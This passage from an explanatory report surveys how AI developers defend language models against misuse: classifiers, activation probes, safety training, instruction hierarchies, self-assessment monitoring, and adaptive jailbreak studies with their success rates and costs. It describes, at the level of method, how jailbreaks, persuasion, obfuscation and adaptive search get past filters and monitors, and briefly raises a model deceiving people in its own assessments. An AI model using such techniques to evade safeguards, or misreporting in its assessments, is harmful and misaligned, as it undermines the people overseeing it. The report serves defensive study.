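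On a popular service, even a low false-positive rate blocks many harmless conversations. Out of ten million harmless conversations, a rate of 0.38% blocks 38,000 and a rate of 0.05% blocks 5,000. If the same traffic also contained 1,000 harmful conversations and the classifier caught 950 of them, about 84% of the blocked conversations would be harmless at the lower rate and about 98% at the higher rate. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a user meant harm, which matters if an operator uses refusals to decide whom to ban.

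Sharma and colleagues found that false positives increased more noticeably on chemistry questions than on traffic as a whole. The overall rate can be low even when the rate for chemists is much higher, because most people never ask about anything close to the forbidden subjects.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) provides a good measurement of the trade-off between missed harm and false positives. It describes a probe that monitors Beam, a model made by Reflection AI, for signs of use in cyberattacks. At a strict threshold, the probe caught 80.2% of harmful sessions and flagged 0.98% of harmless ones. At a looser threshold, it caught 94.1% and flagged 5.44%. The looser threshold therefore cut missed harmful sessions by more than two thirds but increased false positives more than fivefold.

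Many of the harmless sessions in that test closely resembled attacks. On 3,217 ordinary programming sessions, the same two thresholds flagged 0.09% and 0.56%. A classifier's false-positive rate therefore depends on the traffic it receives, which makes rates from different test sets hard to compare. The looser threshold would still raise many false alarms if attacks were rare. With 10,000 ordinary sessions for every harmful one, it would flag about 340 more harmless sessions than the stricter threshold for each additional harmful session it caught.

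Developers choose their thresholds in different ways. Sharma and colleagues capped the false positive rate on several collections of harmless requests, then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. Kramár and colleagues at Google minimised a weighted sum of error rates. They gave false positives on ordinary requests a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false positives on harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks a weight of 2. They explain that real attacks are very rare and that they consider it acceptable to block an occasional security question.

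The right weights depend on how bad the harm would be and how much inconvenience users should bear, so no measurement can determine them. Anthropic has since accepted more false positives in some areas, for example by enlarging the safety margin on its Fable 5 model.

### Classifiers from other developers

Google's system is also a cascade, but it uses two thresholds. It allows requests with a low probe score, flags those with a high score, and sends the rest to a larger language model. The best combinations called the larger model less than 10% of the time and made slightly fewer weighted errors than that model did alone. One needed about a fiftieth of the computation. However, the margins of error overlapped for most settings, so the reduction in computation is better established than the gain in accuracy.

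In tests by Kramár and colleagues at Google, one probe had a weighted error of 2.50% and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 2.04%, which contradicts their statement that the probe outperformed every language model they tested. Their preferred probe missed fewer of a set of published jailbreaks than Flash did (2.41% against 8.74%), but more of the attacks that a model had rewritten as stories (42.46% against 20.65%). Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can't easily control a model's internal activity. Google's results suggest that this depends heavily on the type of attack, although its probes read only prompts, while Anthropic's also read replies.

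Google used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini products. Kramár and colleagues caution that their techniques don't greatly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

OpenAI has published fewer measurements. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its system for GPT-5 starts with a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation concerns biology at all, and runs a second check that needs more compute only if it does. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of a jailbreak instead. Detecting a topic is easier, but it means that every harmless conversation about biology, such as a student's homework, also goes through the second check. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists blocking safeguards and monitoring among the company's protections. OpenAI also published work on activation classifiers that month. Alfano and colleagues describe OpenAI's probe as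 more complex than Anthropic's linear one, with a small neural network that processes each token and a memory of earlier tokens that gradually fades.

Reflection AI's probe tries to locate harm with unusual precision. It is trained on labels for individual requests, actions and explanations within a session. In a controlled comparison, probes trained this way were much better at identifying the harmful parts than probes trained on one label per session, but slightly worse at deciding whether a session contained any harm. A system that intervenes during a session must locate the harm so that it can block a dangerous step and let a refusal or unrelated work continue.

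At the looser threshold, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large open model that read the text. These figures somewhat overstate the probe's advantage, because it also flagged 10.83% of harmless passages, while Kimi K3 flagged 7.21%. The probe still did better when Alfano and colleagues compared the two at equal false-positive rates. On whole sessions, the two were nearly equal, with the probe detecting 94.1% and Kimi K3 92.6%. On short, isolated requests, the language models were better at catching harm with few false alarms. The labels came from a language model, and the researchers left out passages it couldn't classify clearly, which probably made the test easier for every method.

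The probe can also catch a harmful session too late. Of 2,828 harmful sessions, it raised its first alarm before the first harmful passage in 279, during it in 1,586, and after it had ended in 795, or 28%. In the other 168, it never raised an alarm. When the alarm is late, a chatbot's user has already read some harmful text, and an agent that can run programs may have already run its first damaging command.

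The team also replayed attacks that an automated red-teaming system had made on Beam. If every attack flagged by the end of the reply counts as blocked, the probe reduced the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. The number of harmful behaviours for which at least one attack succeeded fell from 77 to 16, out of 88 tested. The red-teaming system had received no feedback from the probe, so it could not adapt to it.

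Even a small probe can slow a model down. When it shared processors with Beam and 64 people used the model at once, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor reduced the loss of output to 0.6%, but this required a fifth processor in addition to the four running the model. A probe also works only with the model whose activations it was trained to read. A company that builds its product on somebody else's closed model can't add its own probe, and has to rely on the developer's or use a classifier that reads text.

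## Safety training, internal detectors and later review

A classifier can stop a harmful reply, but it doesn't change the model that wrote it. Safety training is meant to make such replies less likely. Developers can also look for signs of a jailbreak inside the model, or examine conversations after the model has replied.

### Training on written rules

Early safety training mostly gave a model examples of good answers and left it to infer the rules. In December 2024, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of a safety policy and trains it to reason about that policy before answering.

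Models rather than people wrote the training examples. For each practice request, OpenAI gave a reasoning model the relevant part of the policy and had it work out which rules applied before answering. A judge model, which also had the policy, selected the best examples. OpenAI then removed the policy from the prompts and trained the new model on the reasoning and answers, so the new model had to learn the policy well enough to recall it. In a second stage, a judge model scored the new model's answers against the policy. This judge didn't receive the reasoning, because rewarding the reasoning directly could have taught the new model to write reasoning that merely looked good.

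Suppose a pharmacy's policy lets staff explain what a medicine does but not change a prescribed dose. A trainee who has only watched colleagues may learn to turn away anyone who mentions doses, while one who knows the policy can answer the general question and still refuse to change the dose, even if a customer phrases the request in a new way.

OpenAI reported that o1, a model trained like this, resisted more jailbreaks than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests. The two models differed in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the policy training. In a more informative test, a version whose safety training used only plain English requests resisted encoded and foreign-language jailbreaks nearly as well as one also trained on those forms. This suggests the model had learned something closer to the rule than to the examples, and getting a model to do that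 is the main difficulty in mismatched generalisation.

OpenAI kept the approach from these experiments for later reasoning models. With GPT-5, in August 2025, it added "safe completions", a training method that rewards the most helpful answer the policy allows, instead of teaching the model only to comply or refuse. This suits dual-use requests, where a general explanation may be harmless but a detailed procedure may not be. Anthropic gives less detail about its training. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* describes teaching the model to discuss sensitive topics with care and to distinguish such discussion from attempts to cause actual harm.

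### Whose instructions count

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy in April 2024 to resolve conflicts between instructions from different sources in a model's context. It ranks the operator's system prompt above the user's messages, and both above text from web pages or tools. If a hotel's system prompt limits a chatbot to bookings, a user's instruction to ignore that limit should have no effect.

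To build the training data, the researchers split ordinary requests into parts and placed the parts at different priority levels. The model learned to combine the parts when they were compatible. When instructions conflicted, it learned to answer as though the lower-ranked one were absent. The researchers applied the method to GPT-3.5 Turbo and reported that protection against system prompt extraction improved by 63%, and robustness to kinds of attack deliberately left out of training, including jailbreaks, by up to 34%. However, the trained model sometimes refused harmless requests that resembled attacks.

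OpenAI has continued to train models, including GPT-5, on such a hierarchy. The hierarchy is most useful against prompt injection and users who try to cancel an operator's rules. It helps much less against a false claim of permission, because the claim is a statement of fact rather than an instruction, and a model can rank its sources correctly and still treat the claim as true.

### Circuit breakers

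Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers in June 2024. The method changes the activations that lead to harmful text, so it doesn't depend on the model starting its reply with a refusal. The researchers used one set of harmful examples and another of harmless conversations. Let h₀ be the original model's activations on a piece of text and h the activations of the model in training. In simplified form, the training minimises

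max(0, cos(h₀, h)) on harmful text

|h₀ − h| on harmless text

The first quantity is zero once the new activations no longer point in the original direction, so the model loses the internal pattern it used to produce the harmful text. The second keeps the model's behaviour on everything else close to what it was. A model interrupted this way often produces nonsense rather than a refusal.

Circuit breakers cut the average attack success rate on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct from about 38% to 3.8%, with little loss on standard tests of ability. The protection was much weaker in multi-turn conversations, as the Crescendo results showed, and stronger attacks have reduced it further. Circuit breakers seem to have remained mainly a research method, though the detectors described below also work on activations.

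More conventional training can still be very effective against a known attack. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, gave six models the same requests in plain form and inside well-known fictional personas. On the two most advanced models, the persona versions succeeded on no more than 1% of requests, compared with 5% to 7% for the plain ones. Luo and Han think safety training against fixed personas is the likely reason. That training had apparently made the models more likely to refuse a request when it came with a familiar persona.

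### Signals inside the model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the activations from the layer below. Linear probes, which some developers run in production, check those activations for a learned pattern. Some newer research detectors instead track how a prompt's activations change from layer to layer.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* describes MTK, a detector that compares each new prompt with a reference collection of harmless prompts. MTK finds the harmless prompts whose activations are closest to the new prompt's and records how their ranking changes through the layers. An ordinary request tends to stay near the same kind of harmless prompts throughout. A jailbreak often starts near openly harmful requests and drifts towards harmless ones in later layers, which may be how it avoids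 a refusal. A standard outlier detection method, trained only on harmless prompts, then flags unusual paths through the layers. MTK needs no examples of jailbreaks, so its designers don't have to predict which ones attackers will use.

The researchers tested MTK on four models and ten attacks. On Llama-2-7B, it caught 95% of jailbreaks and flagged 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. It flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods. The 2% is arguably the more impressive figure, because such prompts often cause false positives.

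MTK still caught 85% of jailbreaks on Vicuna-7B when the attacker knew how it worked and had full access to the model. An older detector, which compared activations with a single fixed "refusal" pattern, caught almost none of the attacks designed to evade it. But Llama-2 and Vicuna are small models from 2023, so results on them can't establish how MTK would perform on a current frontier model. A 5% false-positive rate would also be far too high for a system that blocked requests automatically.

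Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, looked for a different signal. They collected activations for many harmless and jailbreak prompts and arranged them in a three-dimensional table X, indexed by prompt n, position in the text t and activation d. They then approximated the table with a small number R of patterns:

X(n, t, d) ≈ Σ a_r(n) b_r(t) c_r(d)

where the sum runs over the R patterns. The values a₁(n) to a_R(n) describe how strongly each pattern appears in prompt n, so a simple classifier can use this short list instead of the full activations. The harmless and jailbreak prompts formed visibly separate groups, and the pattern was similar across several kinds of model, including one that doesn't use the standard transformer design.

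The researchers trained a separate classifier for each layer to find where the groups were easiest to distinguish. In a second experiment, the system skipped the layers with the strongest jailbreak signal while the model was running. This blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts on a version of Llama 3.1 8B and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts.

The model in that experiment was "abliterated", meaning that someone had removed its safety training. Kadali and Papalexakis chose it because ordinary guardrails would have made it hard to tell which refusals came from their method. This isolates the method's effect but doesn't show how much it would add to a model that already refuses most harmful requests. They also caution that a layer where jailbreaks are easy to recognise doesn't necessarily cause them.

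### Having the model review its own conversation

In Anthropic's newest form of later review, Claude assesses the conversations it took part in. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short hidden instruction after each of Claude's replies. Claude responds with a brief assessment that gives the type of any harm, a priority score for human review, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence explanation.

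The system needs little extra computation because the computer has already processed the conversation to write the reply and still has the results in memory. A separate classifier would have to read the whole exchange again. According to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the added computation is below 2%, and the assessments stay out of the later conversation, so they don't influence Claude's next reply.

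According to 凤凰网, Anthropic trained this ability in two stages. First, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, applied the full safety rules to sample conversations and wrote example assessments. Anthropic then trained Claude to reproduce these assessments but not the harmful requests and replies that preceded them, which it did not want Claude to imitate. In the second stage, Anthropic rewarded Claude for using the correct format and labels and for giving a priority score close to the stronger model's.

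On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another model, so misuse that both models overlooked wouldn't count as a miss.

Detection improved with model size, according to 凤凰网, rising from about 16% for the smallest of four sizes to 96% for the largest at the same false-positive rate. The 96% is higher than the result for Fable 5, so the two tests presumably used different conversations. Anthropic also tried leaving all examples of cyberattacks or fraud out of the training data, and detection in those areas hardly fell. A classifier trained on a fixed list of harms would probably do worse on a harm that wasn't listed.

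### Why a flag is not a verdict

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low, but most conversations are harmless. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are harmful and self-assessment catches 78 of them. It will also flag

0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 10,000

harmless ones. The share of flagged conversations that are really harmful is then

78 / (78 + 9,999) ≈ 0.8%

or about one in 130. For even half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008%. Automatic blocking at 1% would be unfair to thousands of people in order to stop a few dozen conversations. Triage is a more reasonable use, because reviewers can start with the highest priority scores and nobody loses access merely because of a flag. Even so, at two minutes each, reading all the flagged conversations would take over 300 hours.

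Repeated flags are much more informative than single ones. If errors were independent, an account with 200 harmless conversations would receive about two false flags on average and have roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of receiving ten or more. But errors aren't independent. A security tester's honest work can look suspicious every day, so someone still has to examine what a repeatedly flagged account was doing. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-priority ones to its safety team.

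Anthropic's partial solution for testers is to let an administrator authorise research on a particular system in a note added to the assessment instruction. Claude then stops flagging work on that system but still flags attacks on others. This authorisation is better evidence than a user's own claim in the conversation because it comes from someone responsible for the account.

Another reason not to use self-assessment for blocking is that it reduced attackers' success only from 79% to 54% when Anthropic tested it that way, 凤凰网 reports. Unlike a silent flag, a block lets the attacker know that something in the last attempt triggered the system, so the attacker can change it and try again.

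O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, raises the more basic objection that a prompt which got a model to help may also lead it to judge the conversation harmless. A separate filter may understand less, but the jailbreak hasn't already worked on it. The weak result for blocking is consistent with this but doesn't prove that the models were fooled this way.

However, an assessment starts a new reply, with its own first words, and the model has been specifically trained to write it. A model that has been led into helping may therefore still label the exchange correctly. According to Zhang and colleagues, self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse since June that Anthropic's other methods missed. 凤凰网 gives two examples: a single customer committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the authorities'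 clearing house for such cases, and a group used Claude Code to automate romance scams. Self-assessment clearly adds to the other layers, but O'Shei is right that it can't replace an independent check. It also inherits any blind spots of the model used to train it, and a future model that would deceive people in its answers could also deceive them in its assessments.

Later review needs records, but Anthropic has agreed not to keep some businesses' conversations, which makes it hard to notice misuse spread over many requests. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports that the company began a public test in November of a system for these customers. The system looks for such misuse while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage.

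### Closed and open-weight models

Who controls a language model's defences depends on whether the model is closed or open-weight. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), a commentary in the terrorism journal *CTC Sentinel*, defines a closed model as one that people can reach only through its developer's interface. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it learned in training.

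| Defence | Closed model | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | The developer can update it for every user | Users can remove it, and old copies remain in use |
| Classifiers on prompts and replies | The developer can run them on every request | They run only if the user installs them |
| Activation detectors | The developer can attach them to the model | The user can attach them or switch them off |
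| Review and account bans | The developer has logs and accounts | The developer has neither |

The operator of a closed service can also decide what happens after a layer intervenes. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* distinguishes blocks by a classifier from refusals by Claude. If a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a business can have it sent automatically to an older model, Opus 4.8. A user whose harmless request is blocked by mistake may then get a worse answer instead of none.

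Some evidence suggests that layers of defence work better together. Luo and Han tested 15 defences against 19 attacks and found that none was always best, but well-chosen combinations greatly improved safety with little loss of usefulness. Their study covered only single prompts, and only defences that screen prompts and replies or modify prompts. It did not measure how much safety training, activation detectors or later review would add.

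Keeping a model closed makes these layers possible but doesn't ensure that its developer uses them well. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests safeguards, estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading closed models. The highest estimate was more than a hundred times the lowest. For two of the models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000.

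FAR.AI's tests of open-weight models show that plain requests can be a misleading measure of safety. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request, but attacks that required little skill got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and programming. In a November test, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly and with up to 99.4% under a simple bypass (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*).

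The DeepSeek test used the company's own online service, where DeepSeek could have placed classifiers around the model just as a closed developer does. Publishing the weights therefore didn't make the failure unavoidable, but it does prevent a complete repair. DeepSeek can improve its service or release a safer version, but it can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

Developers of open-weight models therefore have reason to limit what the models can do, since users can't easily restore a missing ability. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive hacking ability before publishing the weights.

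Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that the reduction was too small to make the model weak at hacking. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two models performed about equally on three simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic released Mythos 5, a closed model, in June. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights roughly five months later, in November, so people could download a model with similar hacking ability without any of the outer layers.

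## How defences hold up against attackers who adapt

Most of the defences described so far were tested against existing attacks, often devised for a different model. A real attacker can study a defence, notice what it blocks and try something else. Circuit breakers, for example, stopped most single-turn attacks but fewer than half of automated Crescendo conversations. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted an attack to this defence, and the attack succeeded 100% of the time.

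### Why old attacks make a poor test

A static test measures how well a guardrail stops a fixed set of known attacks, so it is a poor guide to how well the guardrail would stop new ones. The test is even less informative if the developers used similar attacks to build the guardrail.

Let s(a, D) be the share of harmful requests that attack a gets past defence D. A static test averages s over a fixed list of attacks. A determined attacker only needs the best attack available, so the success rate that matters is

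max s(a, D)

over all the attacks that the attacker could find, including those on the list. This maximum can't be lower than the average on the list, but it can be far higher. Developers who adjust a defence until every listed attack fails bring the average down to zero, perhaps without changing the maximum at all. An adaptive evaluation tries to get close to the maximum by revising attacks against the particular defence.

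Researchers had already met this problem in image recognition. Small changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and researchers call such pictures adversarial examples. Leading conferences published many defences against them, which other researchers regularly broke with variants of simple, known attacks. As Nasr and colleagues recount, training a classifier on a fixed set of altered pictures didn't protect it against new alterations. The approach that did give meaningful protection creates new alterations throughout training, each aimed at the classifier's current weaknesses. In simplified form, it chooses the classifier's parameters θ to minimise

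max L(θ, x + δ)

where x is a picture, δ is the attacker's change to it, L measures the classifier's error, and the maximum runs over all the changes the attacker may make. Even then, the protection covers only the kinds of change that the training allowed for.

Language models are harder to test properly than image models. Algorithms that needed little computing power found adversarial pictures more reliably than any person, so image researchers could run a strong adaptive attack by writing a program. Automated attacks on language models are slower and less reliable, partly because a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. Skilled people often do better. Nasr and colleagues think language-model defences are tested worse than image defences were a decade earlier. Many researchers reuse old collections of prompts or run a general-purpose attack without adapting it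 to the defence.

Static tests can also exaggerate a new model's improvement over its predecessors. OpenAI built its static tests for GPT-6 Astra from prompts that attacking models had written to defeat earlier GPT models, so it expected those earlier models to do worse. In a separate announcement, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the cybersecurity tests used similar prompts, part of the difference comes from how OpenAI selected them. OpenAI did take half the prompts in its static tests from an attacking model it had not used in Astra's training. Astra also improved on earlier models in the adaptive tests, which is better evidence of progress.

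### Twelve published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, reports attacks on 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have near-zero attack success rates. The researchers chose and adapted an attack for each defence and gave it plenty of computing power. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited a flaw in the scoring. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

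| Kind of defence | What it does | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO) | Reminds the model of the user's task or steers it away from harmful replies | Over 95% against all three |
| Training on known attacks (Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign) | Teaches the model to resist examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filters (Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor) | Flags suspicious text with a separate classifier | Over 90% against three, 71% against PIGuard |
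| Hidden checks (Data Sentinel, MELON) | Looks for signs that planted text has changed the model's behaviour, using a test the attacker doesn't know | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen tasks against Data Sentinel; 76% success against MELON, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing these figures across defences, because they generally followed the test in each defence's original paper, so the requests, models and definitions of success differ. PIGuard's 71% doesn't show that it is better than a defence that failed 96% of the time. It is more useful to compare each defence's original result with its result under adaptive attack. MetaSecAlign, for example, went from 2% to 96% on the same set of tasks.

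The results are also more informative about prompt injection than about jailbreaks. Only the tests of RPO and circuit breakers involved users seeking harmful answers. Both defences failed almost completely, but they are only two of the many published defences against jailbreaks.

The tests of filters were unusually favourable to the attacker. The attacking program received each filter's confidence score as well as its decision, whereas a commercial service could keep the score secret. At least three of the four filters were also small classifiers, much less capable than those Anthropic uses to screen prompts and replies. Red-teamers in Anthropic's bounty programmes could also adapt their attacks, but they found few serious vulnerabilities in hundreds of thousands of queries. These filters' 90% failure rate therefore doesn't mean that every filter would fail as often. But Nasr and colleagues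 also got past combinations of several guardrails, so adding more filters of the same kind is unlikely to be enough. They still recommend filters as part of a defence, because filters can stop unsophisticated attackers.

The team also held an online contest in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences. The participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. In a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants, taken together, succeeded every time. A case counted as a success for the participants if any one of them solved it, so a typical participant may well have done worse than the automated search.

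According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI also believes people are still better than automated search at distinguishing an attack that will work widely from one that succeeded by luck. A defence that survives an automated attack could therefore still fail against a skilled person. Nasr and colleagues add that no test of this kind can prove a defence robust. At best, it can show that people tried hard to break the defence and failed.

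### Three Claude models and two attackers

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco's study at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), is the source of the near-zero success rates for familiar ciphers reported earlier. It also tested persuasion and adaptive attacks, using 7,826 harmful requests. As before, a reply counted as harmful only if at least four of the five judge models agreed that it was.

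| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static obfuscation | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Adaptive search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Persuasion, counting only prompts that got a reply | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Adaptive search, counting only prompts that got a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |

Static obfuscation disguises a request in a fixed way, such as with a cipher or role-play template. In one-shot persuasion, an attacking model adds a justification to the request without seeing how the target responds. In adaptive search, the attacking model revises its prompts after seeing the replies.

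The adaptive search succeeded about 50 times as often as static obfuscation on Opus 4.8, and more than 100 times as often on Fable 5. A company that tested only old obfuscation methods would have greatly underestimated the remaining risk. But old attacks still matter for models with weaker safeguards. Struppek and colleagues found that a public jailbreak written for DeepSeek's previous model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

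Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, did worse than Fable 5 on both attacks that they both faced. Part of the reason is that it replied more often. Across the two attacks, Fable 5 returned some text for 56.1% of prompts and Fable 5.1 for 76.4%. An empty reply can't be harmful, so the overall success rate is

share of prompts that got a reply × success rate among those replies

For adaptive search, the figures in the table imply that Fable 5 replied to about 52% of prompts and Fable 5.1 to about 73%. If Fable 5.1 had replied as rarely as Fable 5 but kept its own success rate per reply, its overall success rate would have been about 6.2% instead of 8.8%. The extra replies account for about two thirds of the gap between the two models. They account for much less of the gap for persuasion, where the same adjustment lowers Fable 5.1's rate only from 7.6% to 5.8%, still far above Fable 5's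 0.4%.

Fable 5's low rate under adaptive search may still be real. An attacker who gets an empty reply has failed, and Fable 5 may have returned nothing for exactly the prompts most likely to succeed. But a model can also do well on harmful requests by refusing too much, and the study included no harmless requests to check for this.

Franco also changed the attacking model between rounds. One open-weight model without safety training attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a newer one attacked Fable 5.1 because the first was no longer the strongest available. A stronger attacker would make Fable 5.1 look weaker even if its safeguards were just as good.

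Franco gives three reasons to doubt that a stronger attacker explains the whole difference. The two attackers were similar in size and origin. In one category of harm, adaptive search succeeded less often against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5, which a stronger attacker alone wouldn't cause. Franco also argues that a stronger attacker should help about equally with every kind of attack, whereas the gap was large for persuasion and zero for adaptive search once empty replies were excluded. This last argument is weak, because the study's figures show a gap of 9.7% to 12.1% for adaptive search. A better writer might also help most with one-shot persuasion, because a search gives a weaker writer more chances.

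Testing Fable 5 again with the newer attacker would settle the question, but Franco hasn't done this. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, which it assesses in the same document as Fable 5.1, provide some independent evidence. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than Anthropic's other recent models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests. This fits the larger gap Franco found for one-shot persuasion and makes a real decline in that area more likely, though it may be smaller than the table suggests.

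The exact rates also depend on the judges. An earlier version from June 2026, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), used a majority vote of three judges and reported a rate of over 11% for the strongest attack on Opus 4.8. The later version's stricter panel of five judges probably explains most of the fall to 8.5%. Fable 5 did best of the three models however many judges had to agree, but Opus 4.8 did slightly worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes were enough.

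An 8.8% success rate means that the search found a way to get a harmful answer to about one request in eleven. None of these rates measures universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that work on most requests. About half the successful searches of the two Fable models worked at the first step, and further steps added fewer and fewer successes. Limiting the number of attempts would therefore do little to prevent the easiest successes. The filters and monitoring around a finished product, which Franco didn't model, would probably lower the rates.

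### Raising the cost of an attack

OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model based on deep learning, the technique behind all current chatbots. It aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. Similarly, independent laboratories rate some safes by how many minutes they resist an attack with tools. If time and effort are the right standard, a defence can be worth having even though Nasr and colleagues could break it.

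Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with large computing resources because they wanted to know whether each defence worked, not how hard it was to break. They also argue that a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day doesn't offer the kind of security that cryptography does. This is a reasonable objection to a claim that attacks almost never succeed. But a developer who claims only to slow attackers down has to show how much time or money a successful attack takes. Neither a static test nor an attack with unlimited resources can establish that.

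AISI measures how long its experts need to get past a system's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. An expert found a universal jailbreak for the first system in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, while the second took more than 7 hours and required a new technique. AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, and the answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

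Defences have improved unevenly. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk available from FAR.AI, the head of AISI's red team says one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but far less for other kinds of harm. AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks, with capability accounting for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the improvement mainly to the effort companies put into their defences, so there is little reason to expect safeguards to improve automatically as models do.

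The latest public figure appears to be from May 2026. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's red team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. This test involved a different subject and system, so the drop from seven hours to six doesn't mean that safeguards have weakened. In February 2026 AISI also announced boundary point jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

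Developers' own searches can use far more computation. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red-teaming of Astra took 200,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor, or about 23 years on a single processor. The search found new jailbreaks, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside companies found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. An attacker might need more than 200,000 hours to find a jailbreak, because OpenAI's testers could read the model's private reasoning and internal safety policies, which should have made the search easier. But the total includes work that continued after the first discovery, so an attacker might also need less.

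FAR.AI's estimates in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* are closer to what an attacker would pay. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Finding one that worked in every domain tested cost an estimated $58 for the weakest of the four models and more than $14,000 for the two strongest. These figures assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own tools, and FAR.AI held some attacks back. For some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks, so a skilled person might pay less.

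Even seven hours or $14,000 would be a minor obstacle to a well-funded group that expected to spend months on a weapon. The time matters more if the attacker has to send many suspicious messages to a service that monitors its users. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting the account banned, the chance of making 500 attempts without a ban would be

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

An attacker can open new accounts or first develop the technique on a downloaded model, so the real protection would be weaker than this. But an operator can also learn from failed attempts and fix the weakness before the attacker succeeds.

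Finding a jailbreak also takes more effort than using one. Once somebody publishes a working technique, other people can copy it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it. This is how AISI's expert could jailbreak the first system in 10 minutes. A defence that takes an expert seven hours to break may therefore be easy for novices to break the next day, unless the developer finds out and responds quickly.

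Attackers can also go elsewhere. If several models could give the same harmful help, the cost to the attacker is roughly

min(c₁, c₂, …, c_n)

where c₁ to c_n are the costs of getting it from each model. If one model costs $14,000 to jailbreak and another costs $58, strengthening the first makes no difference to this minimum. FAR.AI draws the same conclusion and wants every developer to meet a minimum standard, based on defences that others already use. Strong safeguards on one model are most valuable while it can do something dangerous that the more poorly defended models can't.

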